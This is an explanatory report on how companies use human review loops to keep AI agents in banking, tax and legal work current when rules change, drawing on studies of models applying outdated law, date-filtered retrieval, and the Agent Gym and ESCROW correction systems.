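# Human review of AI agents in regulated work, where rules change faster than models are retrained

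## What is a human review loop, and why does the speed of rule changes matter?

A human review loop is a way of supervising an AI system after its launch. People check some of the system's work and record what went wrong, the company uses their findings to change the system, and the checking continues. These loops are useful to firms in banking, health care and tax, which now give legally regulated work to agents. An agent is a language model that follows instructions, looks things up and takes actions with software tools. At a mortgage lender, it might read an applicant's payslips, compare them with the tax forms and report whether the figures are consistent.

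An agent like that can start making mistakes even though nothing in it has changed. If a tax rate rises on 1 January, an answer that was right on 31 December is wrong the next day. *AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud design for correcting agents after launch, and calls this problem the "static agent dilemma": the agent's behaviour stays as it was at launch while the rules of the business change. In the usual repair, as the paper describes it, an expert in the business spots a problem and explains it informally, an engineer interprets the explanation and edits the code or the instructions, and the expert then checks whether the new version does what she meant. The paper calls this process "slow, lossy, error-prone", but it is also presenting an alternative, so that judgement deserves somewhat less weight. Most of the evidence on review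 loops comes from companies that build or run the systems, and much of it concerns company procedures rather than statutes.

### Where a rule can sit

An agent is built around a trained model that chooses the next output, such as a sentence, a search or a call to a payroll tool. Machine-learning researchers call it the policy model because they use "policy" for whatever maps a situation to an action, whereas a bank's lending policy is a document. The two senses often appear together. For example, *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Canadian bank BMO about maintaining an agent that audits mortgage paperwork, uses the term "policy agent" for an agent that works from "policy documents". To avoid confusion, "rule" here means any written requirement, whether it comes from a statute, a regulator or the company's own reading of either, and "policy model" means the trained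 network.

A rule can influence the agent's output from several places, including the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. A model trained on enough tax guides can reproduce an old allowance. Nobody put the figure there on purpose, and it can't be corrected by editing a file, so the usual remedy is more training. Companies that rent a model may not control its training. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how leading language models evaluate rules with exceptions, reports that models change under the same name without announcement.

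The prompt is the text sent to the model with each request. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes a system that turns written governance rules into prompts. Its developers tried it on a human-resources application and a security operations centre. They tuned their prompts mostly on GPT models and suspect this is partly why other models did worse. So a rule that works in one model's prompt may need rewording when the company switches models.

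A skill is a written procedure for one kind of task, kept outside the model's weights. BMO's agent has more than 100 skills, which the developers derived from 78 policy documents. They cover 23 types of document, such as payslips and bank statements. Each skill links to the clause it came from, so when a clause changes, someone can look up which skills depend on it.

The agent may also find rules by retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents and places the relevant text in the model's input. The store is easy to update, provided that somebody also removes the old text or marks the dates it covers. Otherwise, a search can return both the old and new versions.

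Finally, a rule can be written into ordinary software. In BMO's agent, a function rather than the language model checks whether a payslip's employment-insurance deductions exceed the statutory ceiling. *Confidently Wrong* keeps the language model out of the decision altogether. A model helps write the rules as code, experts supply test cases, and the code then decides each case. A change in the model's behaviour should then show up as a failed test. The paper leaves open whether a wrong rule could pass those tests by coincidence.

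These places differ in how fast a company can change them:

| Where the rule sits | What a change involves | Rough time, with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | New training data, a training run, a fresh evaluation of the whole model | Weeks to months |
| Prompt | Rewriting a passage and rerunning test cases | Hours to days |
| Skill | Rewriting one procedure and checking others that refer to it | Hours to days |
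| Retrieved documents | Replacing or dating the old text, updating the search index | Minutes to a day |
| Software code | Changing a number or a function and releasing a new version | Hours for a number, weeks for new logic |

These times are order-of-magnitude estimates based on ordinary software practice, and a given company could be well outside them. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues argue that companies can update rules kept outside the model's weights "instantly", but they give no timings. Saving an edit is instant, but finding out whether it works takes longer, and Shu and colleagues name repeated evaluation as the main bottleneck in their system. They object to retraining mostly because it makes changes harder to control. They consider retrained weights hard to audit or roll back, whereas a compliance officer can read and approve a changed paragraph.

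The same rule is often stored in several places. A deduction ceiling may be in the code, in a worked example inside a skill, and in what the model learned from an older tax guide. Correcting only one copy leaves the agent with conflicting versions.

### What people check, and when

Under prior approval, a person must accept an output or action before it takes effect, as when a loan officer signs each decision letter. This can stop a wrong answer from reaching a customer. Under sampled review, the agent acts on its own and people later check a selection of what it did. They usually find a wrong answer after it has gone out, so the value of sampled review is in preventing similar errors.

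Escalation sends selected cases to a person and lets the rest through. Choosing which cases to send is difficult, and *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a statistical method for doing it. Experts first grade a pilot batch of the AI's outputs. The company then considers many settings, each of which combines the score an output needs from an automatic verifier to skip human handling with the number of rounds allowed. A statistical test keeps only the settings that meet the company's quality standard on the pilot data, and the company picks the one expected to automate the most cases. The paper proves that the chosen setting meets the standard with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk of error the company will accept. The proof does not assume that the verifier's scores are reliable.

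The pilot needs to resemble the work that follows. If a rule changes the week after the pilot, the experts will have graded its outputs against a requirement that no longer applies, and an agent that confidently follows the old rule could score well and escalate nothing. The company would then have to grade a new pilot.

"Human-in-the-loop" covers all of this and more, so the term reveals little about what a company actually does. Some authors mean that a person approves every output in advance. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues mean that experts review cases and approve each new correction rule, which software then applies without anyone checking the individual output. They also use the phrase for training methods that learn from people's ratings. Some authors use "human-on-the-loop" for sampled review and supervision of the system as a whole. A vendor who advertises a human in the loop may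 therefore be promising that a person will approve every decision, or only that someone will look at a spreadsheet once a month.

### Rules about the work, and one that changed over a weekend

Two kinds of rules apply to an agent in regulated work. Rules about the work, such as tax rates, lending criteria and standards of care, would apply even if a person did the job. Rules about AI apply because a machine does it, and may cover record-keeping, disclosure or human oversight. Both kinds change; the European Union's AI Act, for example, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages over several years. A new rule about AI mostly changes how the company has to run the agent, whereas a new rule about the work changes which answers are correct, and can take effect at very short notice.

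US import duties are a well-documented example. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. On Friday 20 February he signed a proclamation imposing a 10% surcharge on most imports under a different law. According to the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, the surcharge took effect at 12:01 a.m. on Tuesday 24 February. The journal put the proclamation on public inspection at 11:15 that morning and published it on the 25th. Anyone relying only on the journal would have learned of the surcharge about eleven hours after it took effect.

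Customs had moved a little faster. The National Law Review dates the agency's collection instructions to 23 February, and Thomson Reuters (2026), in a notice to users of its customs software, dates the detailed filing guidance to 24 February. That guidance contained the tariff codes, exemptions and special cases an agent would need to answer a question about a real shipment.

Other US tariff rules have changed quickly too. On 2 April Trump signed new rules for metals tariffs that took effect on 6 April. When the surcharge expired on 24 July, tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on 60 trading partners replaced it the same minute, as Wiseman and Anderson (2026) reported for the Associated Press the evening before in *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries*. The US tariff schedule had reached its tenth revision by the end of 2024, according to International Trade Today's *ITC Posts 2025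 Harmonized Tariff Schedule; Changes Took Effect Jan. 1* (2025). In 2025 it reached its thirty-second by 5 December, according to *2025 HTS Revision 32* (2025) from the US International Trade Commission (USITC), which maintains the schedule. Tariffs are an extreme case, and many changes to tax and lending law follow a published timetable with months of warning.

### Correction time

Correction time is the time from a rule taking effect to the agent reliably following it. It is the sum of five steps:

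correction time = noticing + interpreting + editing + testing + releasing

Work that a company finishes before the effective date does not count toward the total, so the total can be zero if the company has enough warning. Companies had a little over three days' warning of the February surcharge, and two of those days fell on a weekend.

People can notice a rule change by watching the sources of law or when reviewers run into wrong answers. BMO's system uses both kinds of signal. It compares amended policies with the existing skills to find clauses that no skill covers, and it collects reviewers' notes and overrides. Watching the law is probably better for catching a sudden change, because reviewers can only find an error after the agent has made it.

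Interpreting a rule change is hard because an announced or proposed rate may not be in force. On Saturday 21 February, the day after signing the 10% proclamation, Trump announced on social media that he was raising the rate to 15%. Mondaq's *Understanding The New Section 122 Tariffs*, a lawyers' briefing from those days, pointed out that no order had followed. The surcharge was still 10% when it expired in July. A company that promptly updated its agent to match the post would have given it the wrong rate. Acting on a proposal can cause the same error. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* lists many tariffs that the US Trade Representative proposed on 25 November 2026, with comments open until 5 January 2027. The existing rates apply until those proposals are adopted.

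The editing may involve changing a calculation method as well as a number. The April metals rules moved the duty from the value of the metal in a product to the full customs value of the product, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Resets Section 232 Metals Tariffs* (2026). An agent that had the new percentages but used the old method would still have produced wrong bills.

Testing has to cover dates as well as rates. The same product from the same country, loaded onto a ship on 22 February, could owe different tariffs depending on when it entered the United States. If it entered on 23 February, the old emergency tariffs applied and the surcharge did not. If it entered on 26 February, neither applied, because the proclamation exempted goods already in transit that arrived before the 28th. If it entered on 1 March, the importer owed the 10% surcharge, unless the product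 was on the list of exemptions. The old rule still applies to any later question about the 23 February entry, and such questions were bound to arise because the court's decision led to refunds. Each regression test, a past case that a company reruns after each change, therefore needs a date, because the correct answer depends on it.

Releasing too early is also an error. The July tariffs had been public as a proposal for about a month, long enough for companies to prepare. But India's rate fell from the proposed 12.5% to 10%, so a company that had loaded the proposed figures would have had to correct them on the final evening.

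An invented example shows what the delay costs. Suppose an agent gives 10,000 answers a day, 2% of them touch a rule that has just changed, and 60% of those still follow the old version:

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 120 wrong answers a day

At 120 wrong answers a day, the total is 1,200 after 10 days and 7,200 after 60. A company risks roughly the 60-day total if it leaves the correction to the next retrained model. The 10 days consist of three to notice the rule change, two to interpret it, one to edit, three to test and one to release. Instant editing would prevent 120 errors, while noticing the change on the first day instead of the third would prevent 240.

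An untested edit can cause more wrong answers than it fixes. The agent gives 360 wrong answers during the three days of testing, or 120 a day. But if an untested edit fixes those 120 and breaks 2% of the other 9,800 daily answers, the agent gives 196 wrong answers a day, on subjects where no rule has changed and nobody has a reason to look.

Random checks would be slow to reveal the original problem. A reviewer who reads 100 of the 10,000 answers each day would see an average of 1.2 of the 120, and none on about three days in ten. The 60% is the input a company is least likely to know beforehand, since it depends on how often the agent uses the old rule even when given the new one.

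## How do agents go wrong when a rule changes?

The 60% in that example was an assumption, but researchers have measured how often language models answer from the wrong version of a law. The rate depends a lot on whether the wrong version comes from training, a search or an old instruction. A model may also have the right text but misjudge which version governs the case.

Most of the measurements come from university tests on published statutes, not from vendors. In these tests, a model answers single questions, which is simpler than auditing a mortgage file.

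### Old law from training

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, and the model has no information about later amendments unless someone supplies it. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) measured the effect in *Asking For An Old Friend*, using questions about German federal law. One question concerns a tenant who objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Before 1 January 2025, the Civil Code required a signed, written objection, so the email would have been invalid. Since then, an email has been enough.

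The test has 312 questions from six statutes covering civil law, criminal procedure, tax, building and commerce. In 115 of them, including the tenant's, the law changed after 1 November 2024, a date later than the training cutoffs of both models tested, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Another 113 depend on a single provision that has since changed, so the correct answer uses the older version. The last 84 need several provisions, at least one in an older version. A Gemini model wrote the questions and answers, and two senior law students and a lawyer then rejected more than half of what it produced.

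Without any documents, ChatGPT-5.1 got the outcome right on 40% of the 115 questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Many of these questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would do about as well. Neither model ever earned full marks for its legal reasoning. The prompt told both to refuse if they lacked the information, which Claude did 22 times and ChatGPT never did. This difference matters more to a company than the scores, because software can pass a refusal to staff, while a confident wrong answer goes to the customer.

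### Searches that return the wrong version

Retrieval should fix this if the search finds the right text. Most retrieval systems turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts passages with similar meanings close together, and return the passages nearest to the question. This works badly for successive versions of a law. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) gives the example of Article 219 of the French tax code, which set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. The versions share an article number and most of their wording, so they all match a question about corporate tax about equally well, and which one ranks first is close to random. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (De Martim, 2025) calls this mix-up "diachronic naivety".

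*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work in which outdated documents led models to abandon correct answers. Stating when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger models.

A company has to find old text before it can delete it. Britain's Department for Business and Trade (DBT, 2026) audited its web pages while trying to stop AI tools from giving out false information about government. It immediately found 150 pages that were meant to be current but no longer had an owner and hadn't been updated in five years. Each had fewer than 11 views in that time. Low readership doesn't prevent errors, because a rarely viewed page can still be the closest match to somebody's question.

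Deleting every old version causes trouble too, because questions about earlier years still need it.

### New law applied to old cases

In another of the German questions, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver on 3 March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful at the time, but it would have been lawful under an amendment that took effect on 24 August 2017. An agent that checks only the current code will therefore wrongly clear the officer.

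Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested this on a large scale in China, where a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. They collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. Courts had decided half of them under the old statutes, because the events came before the Code, and half under the Code. The researchers removed the courts' reasoning, gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, and asked which provisions applied. Each run used 100 cases of each kind, with four runs in the main experiment. The score is the overlap between the model's list and the court's:

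score = provisions cited by both, in the same version ÷ all provisions cited by either

A model therefore loses marks for citing too much as well as too little. With their stronger reasoning settings on, all nine models scored above 0.70 on the Code cases and below 0.25 on the older ones. Citing the Code where the court had used an earlier statute accounted for 69% to 94% of the errors, depending on the model and weighted by case.

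A lack of legal knowledge explains little of this. In multiple-choice tests, the models matched a provision to the right statute 88% to 100% of the time, and all of them scored above 80% on the rules that determine which law applies at a given time. *LexKairos* (2026), a newer benchmark, also separates knowing which version was in force on a given day from reasoning about a case. More computation didn't reliably help either. A small Qwen model scored 0.29 on the older cases with extended reasoning off and 0.02 with it on.

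Scores on the older cases improved a good deal when the researchers added a hint to the prompt about the timing of events and whether new law applies to the past, without saying which version to choose. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from about 0.14 to about 0.5, and GPT-5.4 at high effort from 0.24 to 0.42. Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from about 0.02 to somewhere between 0.10 and 0.13. Even with the hint, the best scores were only around a half.

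Old-law cases make up half the Chinese set by design, probably a much larger share than in a bank's daily work. But they do come up in audits, appeals and refund claims, where wrong answers tend to be expensive.

### An old rule left in the instructions

Agents receive prompts and skills without searching for them, so cleaning up the document store doesn't remove outdated rules from them. The closest measurement of this risk comes from experiments on what models do when the text they are given contradicts what they learned in training.

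Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, built 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. The questions draw on 880 pairs of documents dating from 1953 to 2025. Seven models answered them with no documents, then with the originals, then with copies that a Gemini model had altered to point towards a wrong answer, for example by changing effective dates or exceptions. The prompt allowed the models to disregard text that looked misleading.

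The models mostly answered incorrectly when given the altered documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70.5% from memory, 97.5% with the true documents and 14.0% with the altered ones. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 62.6%, 92.5% and 13.4% under the same conditions. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. In a separate experiment on the smaller GPT-OSS 20B, the researchers altered only a fifth of the text, and the model scored 36%, compared with 88% with the true documents. An agent with one outdated paragraph in a long prompt faces a roughly similar situation.

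The comparison probably overstates the danger, because the researchers wrote the alterations to mislead, whereas an expired tax rate is just out of date. But an expired rate is harder to spot than a forged one, since it was once correct and has a genuine source.

The paper's figures only partly support two of its other conclusions, that larger models defer more to false documents and that models do worse with such documents in law than in medicine. The 20B and 120B versions of GPT-OSS did equally badly on altered legal texts, and the larger of two Qwen models did slightly better than the smaller. Four of the seven models scored lower with altered medical texts than with altered legal ones. The paper gives a company choosing a model for tax work little reason to favor a larger or a smaller one.

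### What filtering by date fixes

A date filter removes the versions that were not in force on the day that matters, before the model sees anything. In the German system, software first picks the date out of the question with a simple text pattern. The model names the statute that seems relevant. The software then keeps only the versions that satisfy

start date ≤ date of the events ≤ end date

and searches among those. The model receives the surviving paragraphs and writes its answer.

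Prior and colleagues compared two search methods. One used embeddings to retrieve the six closest passages. The other showed the model the statute's table of contents and let it choose paragraphs, much as a lawyer might. They also tested the models with no documents and with web search. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model earned full marks for the outcome.

| Questions | Model | No documents | Web search | Date filter, embeddings | Date filter, table of contents |
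|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law changed after cutoff (115) | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 | 63 | 87 | 83 |
| Older law, one provision (113) | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 | 64 | 79 | 81 |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 40 | 50 | 44 |
| Older law, several provisions (84) | ChatGPT-5.2 | 43 | 39 | 57 | 62 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 64 | 74 | 79 |
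| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27 | 30 | 39 | 45 |

Another Gemini model graded the answers. A legal expert independently scored 192 of them and agreed closely with the model on outcomes, but less on whether an answer cited the right provisions.

The choice of search method made little difference. On the questions about recent amendments, none of the gaps between the two methods was statistically significant. But when Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for a subset of the questions, they report a "substantial drop in accuracy". They don't say how large the drop was, although much of their argument depends on it.

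The Article 219 example suggests why. A better search engine is more likely to find Article 219 but no more likely to pick the right one of five near-copies, because little in the wording of the question favours one over another. Once the filter leaves only one copy, a fairly ordinary search is enough.

Web search was a poor substitute. It helped Claude a lot, but ChatGPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on both sets of older-law questions. With web search on, the models also scored about 0.20 to 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the events happened before late October 2014. Prior and colleagues suspect that web search favours recent pages and so returns the current statute too often.

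The task stayed difficult after filtering, and DeepSeek reached the right outcome only about half the time at best. Questions that combine several provisions were harder, since each provision may have changed in a different year. With the filter and embeddings, ChatGPT-5.2 reached the right outcome on 57% of these questions but earned full marks for reasoning on only 18%, and it refused to answer 20 of the 84. Every question in the test contained a date, but customers often leave the date out, and a real file may contain a dozen dates.

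The French test gave a much clearer result. Cymbler and colleagues, at the Paris company Talia and at Databricks, collected 32,436 versions of French tax provisions, including 94 of a single article on tax-exempt income. They wrote 209 questions that ask for a figure as it stood on a given date, and a French tax professional reviewed them. Eleven models averaged 3.0% accuracy from memory, 2.7% when given the current text of the right article, and 98.3% when the system found the article and then selected the version for that date.

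The two low scores are weak evidence of how often models fail on ordinary tax questions, because the researchers kept only questions that no model had answered from memory in four attempts. They also screened out questions whose answer still appeared in the current article, with one exception that they kept as a check. The 98.3% figure is more informative. When the researchers gave the models the correct article and left only the choice of version to the software, the average rose to 99.1%, so the problem of choosing the version was nearly solved in this setting.

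It's also an easy setting, because about 84% of the questions name the article and the model only has to copy out a figure. The German questions ask it to decide a case, which probably explains much of the gap between 98% and the German scores. Talia has kept its search system private, so other researchers can rescore the published answers but can't rerun the search. The scoring used fixed text and number matching, partly because an automated judge could share the models' bias towards current law.

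*Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) trains a search agent to look for provisions from the right period, instead of fixing the filter in software.

All of this depends on knowing when each version of a rule was in force. France publishes every version of its tax articles with machine-readable start and end dates. Germany has no official equivalent, so Prior and colleagues had to use a private website, buzer.de. Having a language model assemble the versions from the amending acts is risky. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites earlier work in which models reproduced the amended text exactly in 50% of cases with a single amendment and 21% of cases with a chain of them. Company procedures are probably dated less reliably than either country's statutes, since many carry only the date the file was last saved, which may be when someone fixed a typing error months after the rule took effect.

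A filter with reliable dates should also exclude laws that have passed but aren't yet in force. The French collection includes articles that take effect as late as 2031. The test had no questions about these articles, so how well the filter excludes them is unknown.

### New York's business chatbot

Clear public cases of a deployed assistant giving superseded rules are hard to find, partly because outsiders can rarely see what text the assistant was using. One possible case is the MyCity chatbot, which New York City launched in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Five months later, The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that the chatbot told employers they could take workers' tips, landlords that they could reject tenants because of their source of income, and businesses that they could refuse cash. It also got the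 minimum wage wrong.

The cash answer seems to reflect old law, since refusing cash was legal in New York until the city banned it in 2020. An out-of-date minimum wage would also fit this explanation. But the rules on tips and tenants' income were not new, so superseded law is a poor explanation for those errors, and the reporting identifies no technical cause for any of them. The cash ban was also about three years old when the chatbot launched, so if outdated text caused the error, the city had plenty of time to replace it.

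In *New York City's AI chatbot* (2024), Offenhartz reported for the Associated Press that the city was leaving the tool online. Officials later added disclaimers, improved some answers and apparently limited the questions it would answer. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

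The cash answer could have come from an outdated prompt, a stale page or the model's training. A company that stores each answer with the exact text its agent received can at least check whether that text included the old rule. New York may have had such records, but they haven't appeared in the coverage.

### What a date cannot settle

Someone has to choose the date for the filter, and that choice can be a legal question. Huang and colleagues describe a 2023 judgment on a 2016 guarantee, between which China's new Civil Code took effect. Chinese courts normally apply the law from the time of the events, but they can apply the Code to earlier events to fill a gap in the old law or to protect the parties better. A filter set to 2016 would hide the Code even when one of these exceptions applies.

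Sometimes the statute doesn't contain the answer. Cymbler and colleagues dropped four questions about a tax ceiling that rises every year with an official index. The authorities publish the new figure in administrative guidance, so an agent with a complete archive of the tax code would still lack it.

A court ruling can also change the correct answer without changing the text of the law. When the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026, the wording of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act stayed the same, so a date filter over that statute would return the same page before and after the ruling. Prior and colleagues do not settle how far their results apply to common-law countries such as the United States, where much of the law changes through precedent.

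The same difficulty arises with a new rule that no regulator has interpreted yet. Suppose that from 1 March a law requires lenders to take "reasonable steps" to verify an applicant's income. The filter will return the right text from that day, but two competent lawyers could disagree about whether a screenshot from a banking app is a reasonable step. The agent will answer anyway, probably with confidence, unless the company has told it to pass such questions to a person. A reviewer who marks that answer wrong in April is giving an opinion, and another reviewer might have marked it right.

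The company can choose an interpretation of the statute, date it, and record that it is the company's own and not the regulator's. If the regulator publishes guidance in June that rejects screenshots, the statute's wording and start date will stay the same. A filter that tracks only versions of the statute will therefore return the same page, and the agent will keep accepting screenshots until somebody changes the company's interpretation.

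## How does a reviewer's finding change what the agent does?

A reviewer's note has no effect until somebody finds which part of the agent caused the wrong answer, writes a correction that also covers future cases, checks that it breaks nothing else, approves it and releases it. A lender that decides to stop accepting banking-app screenshots, for example, has to complete these steps before its agent's answers reflect the decision. Two designs published in August 2026 describe this work in detail. Agent Gym, from Google Cloud, leaves the agent unchanged and corrects its output afterwards, while ESCROW, from BMO, rewrites the skills that the agent follows.

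### From a note to a test case

One of BMO's findings concerns payslips. The agent should copy the printed figure for regular pay, then check it against the hourly rate times the hours worked. Reviewers noticed that the agent was recording the calculated amount as the printed figure, so the two numbers would always match, even if an applicant had altered the one on the payslip.

In the system that Shu and colleagues describe, a language model turns a note like this into a test case with two parts. The first states the failure in words: the figure must come from the printed line, and the multiplication is only a cross-check. The second is a task the agent can rerun, with criteria for passing and, where the note supplies it, the expected answer. If the model can't reconstruct the right answer from the note, it is instructed to skip the note, so a reviewer who writes only "wrong figure" may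 contribute nothing. About 3% of the feedback is general advice that no test could score. The system shows this advice to the agent alongside the relevant skill, but nobody measures its effect.

When a policy is amended, a model similarly drafts a test case for each clause that no skill covers. An amendment that changes only a number may be harder to catch, because a skill already covers that subject. Shu and colleagues don't report how many amendments this method finds.

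Agent Gym can also flag cases before any reviewer sees them. A live case has no known answer, so the software compares the agent's decision with a "rules book", a plain-language document that sets out every check, threshold and reason for rejection. Ordinary code first confirms that each value came from the right source and that the agent skipped no required step. A language model then sorts the rules into related groups, which it updates only when the book's text changes, and tests the case against each group. If it finds a violation, it runs the test twice more and reports the violation only if all three runs agree.

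Requiring all three runs to agree reduces false alarms but misses more real violations. If the model notices a type of violation 80% of the time and the runs are independent, all three will flag it only 0.8³ = 51% of the time. The published version also treats ambiguous cases as compliant. More importantly for rule changes, the check depends on an up-to-date rules book. If the book still contains last year's tax rate, the check will treat an agent that applies that rate as compliant.

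### Finding the cause

A wrong answer might come from the model, a skill, a retrieved document or a faulty tool. Rerunning the case often doesn't reveal which, because the model's output varies and the databases it reads may have changed. *Chronicle* (2026) describes software that records every model output and tool result, so that a developer can replay the failed run with one component changed and the rest supplied from the recording. If replacing an outdated document produces the right answer, the document was at least part of the cause. The recording then becomes a regression test. In a small trial on six recorded failures, these tests flagged every uncorrected version and accepted every correction.

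Smaller tests can also help find the cause of an error. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) gives the example of checking whether an agent's knowledge base returns a newly added company policy. If it does and the agent still answers wrongly, improving retrieval won't help.

One early mistake can also cause many later ones. In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills*, Vo, Doshi and Sheinin (2026) tested two IBM skills that divide revenue and costs among business applications, where an agent that fetches the wrong data at the start will fail most of the calculations that follow. They linked each check to the ones it depends on, which reduced the average number of failed checks to investigate from 6.34 per run to 2.65. They drew the links themselves and did not independently confirm that the remaining failures were the true causes.

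BMO's system looks for causes shared by several cases. It divides the cases into batches and gives each batch to a separate model call, which proposes skills to change and explains why. The system drops any skill edit that fewer than 40% of these calls propose, and another call merges the rest. The system reshuffles the batches each round so that related failures have more chances to appear together.

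The payslip notes show why grouping helps. Reviewers reported that the agent was also calculating total deductions and year-to-date net pay when it should have read them. Under the revised skill's general rule for printed totals, the agent confirms that the total appears on the page and leaves the field blank if it doesn't.

The vote works better for repeated mistakes than for a new law. On the first day after a change, perhaps one case involves the new rule. If there are five batches, only one model call sees that case, but an edit needs support from two calls. The system will drop the edit unless another call proposes changing the same skill for some other reason. The merging call also has instructions to discard one-off suggestions. A company using this design would therefore need a separate route for amendments it already knows about.

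### Writing the correction

ESCROW puts the correction into the skill itself. The model that rewrites a skill receives the skill's full text, short descriptions of related skills, and a few past cases that the skill handles correctly and should keep handling correctly.

Agent Gym adds a correction rule that runs after the agent has finished. An expert opens a case and describes the problem in ordinary language, and a language model proposes the rule's conditions and action. Each condition is one of 21 kinds of fixed comparison, such as whether a field equals a value, contains a word or exceeds an amount. The rule applies only if all its conditions hold. For example, a rule might change the tax rate to 10% if the service is catering and the agent has entered 8%.

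The simplest action a rule can take is to set one field to a fixed value. A rule can also have a language model fill in certain fields, or continue a case that the agent rejected too early. The results of these two actions aren't fully predictable, although the trigger is. The software keeps the agent's original output beside the corrected one, so an auditor can see both.

Before the expert can approve the rule, the software checks whether its format is valid, whether it matches the case that prompted it, and whether it also matches other cases in a sample. If the rule misses the original case, the model broadens the conditions. If it matches unintended cases, the model narrows them, for instance by adding a vendor's name or a range of amounts. If three attempts fail, the expert sees the rule with a warning.

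Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues write that this process "guarantees rule correctness", but the tests check only which cases a rule affects. A rule that set the catering rate to 12% by mistake would pass all three, and the expert would have to catch the error. The narrowing step also works poorly for changes in the law. A new catering rate applies to every caterer, yet the software may treat the other caterers' invoices as unintended matches and limit the rule to one vendor. The expert can ask for a revision, which goes through the same tests.

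Google has published working code for an agent that processes invoices, including the rules-book check, the correction rules and the expert's approval step. The code backs up the rules before every change. People wrote the rules book by hand. Software to draft one from an agent's code is only planned, as are dashboards, reviews of unused rules and a record of whether each rule's corrections turn out to be right. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the invoice agent and no deployment results. A conference notice, Google Cloud's *Self-evolving agents*, announces case studies on finance workflows but also contains no results.

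The missing review features matter because a correction can also become outdated. If the catering rate returns to 8% next year and the agent applies it correctly, the old rule will change the agent's correct answer to 10%. Agent Gym's record of each rule includes who approved it and when, but the paper mentions no expiry date.

### Rerunning old cases

Rewriting instructions can remove requirements that nobody meant to change. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) reports an extreme test in which two models each rewrote the policies of an airline and a retail service thirty times, with no feedback on the agent's performance. The agent's pass rate on 164 customer-service tasks fell from 64.0% to 25.6% with one model and from 72.6% to 18.9% with the other.

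The rewrites were more likely to lose details that the models would not have written into such a policy themselves. Restoring those details raised the pass rates to 48.2% and 37.8%, while restoring the other lost details didn't help. This matters especially in regulated work, where deadlines, thresholds and exceptions are often arbitrary and a model can't guess them from the subject. A real review loop should do better than this experiment because it has feedback, but only if somebody reruns the old cases and sees which ones now fail.

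Choosing which cases to rerun is difficult. In ordinary software, developers can often trace which tests depend on the code they changed. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that developers can't directly tell which test questions are affected by a change to a language-model agent. A new sentence about payslips could change how the agent reads a tax form.

BMO's system tests every candidate, meaning every proposed new set of skills, on the current cases and a sample of old ones. It sorts cases into three categories. "General" cases are routine, "hallucination" cases involve values that aren't in the source documents, and "special" cases are ones the policies don't explicitly cover. A candidate is admitted only if

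PR_c(new) ≥ (1 − ε) PR_c(start) for every category c

where PR_c is the pass rate in category c and ε is the loss the company will tolerate. BMO sets ε at 0.05. In this invented example, each category has 70 cases:

| Category | Passes at start | Passes with new skills | Lowest rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 56 (80%) | 66 (94%) | 76% |
| Hallucination | 49 (70%) | 59 (84%) | 66.5% |
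| Special | 42 (60%) | 35 (50%) | 57% |
| Total | 147 (70%) | 160 (76%) | no limit |

The system rejects the new skills because the special category has fallen to 50%, below its floor of 57%. A company that looked only at the total would release them, since they pass 13 more cases overall. The tolerance allows for the agent's natural variation between runs. The special category could lose two cases and still pass, since 40 out of 70 is just above the floor.

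The floor depends on the pass rate at the start of the run, not on the previous version. If the floor moved with each version, every new one could lose another 5% and still be admitted. After ten rounds, a category could be at

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

of its first pass rate, so the special category could fall from 60% to 36% without failing a single comparison. With a fixed floor, it can't go below 57%.

That protection lasts for one run, which may include many candidates. The next run sets a new floor from its own starting skills, so losses can build up across runs. BMO's repeated test used 15-day periods, or about 24 a year. If every run lost the full 5% allowed, performance after a year would be about 29% of its original level (0.95²⁴). That is unlikely, but a company could rule it out by keeping the floor from the last version that a person approved.

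Gains can also offset losses within a category. If an edit breaks all five cases on one tax rule and fixes five unrelated cases in the same category, the category's pass rate doesn't change.

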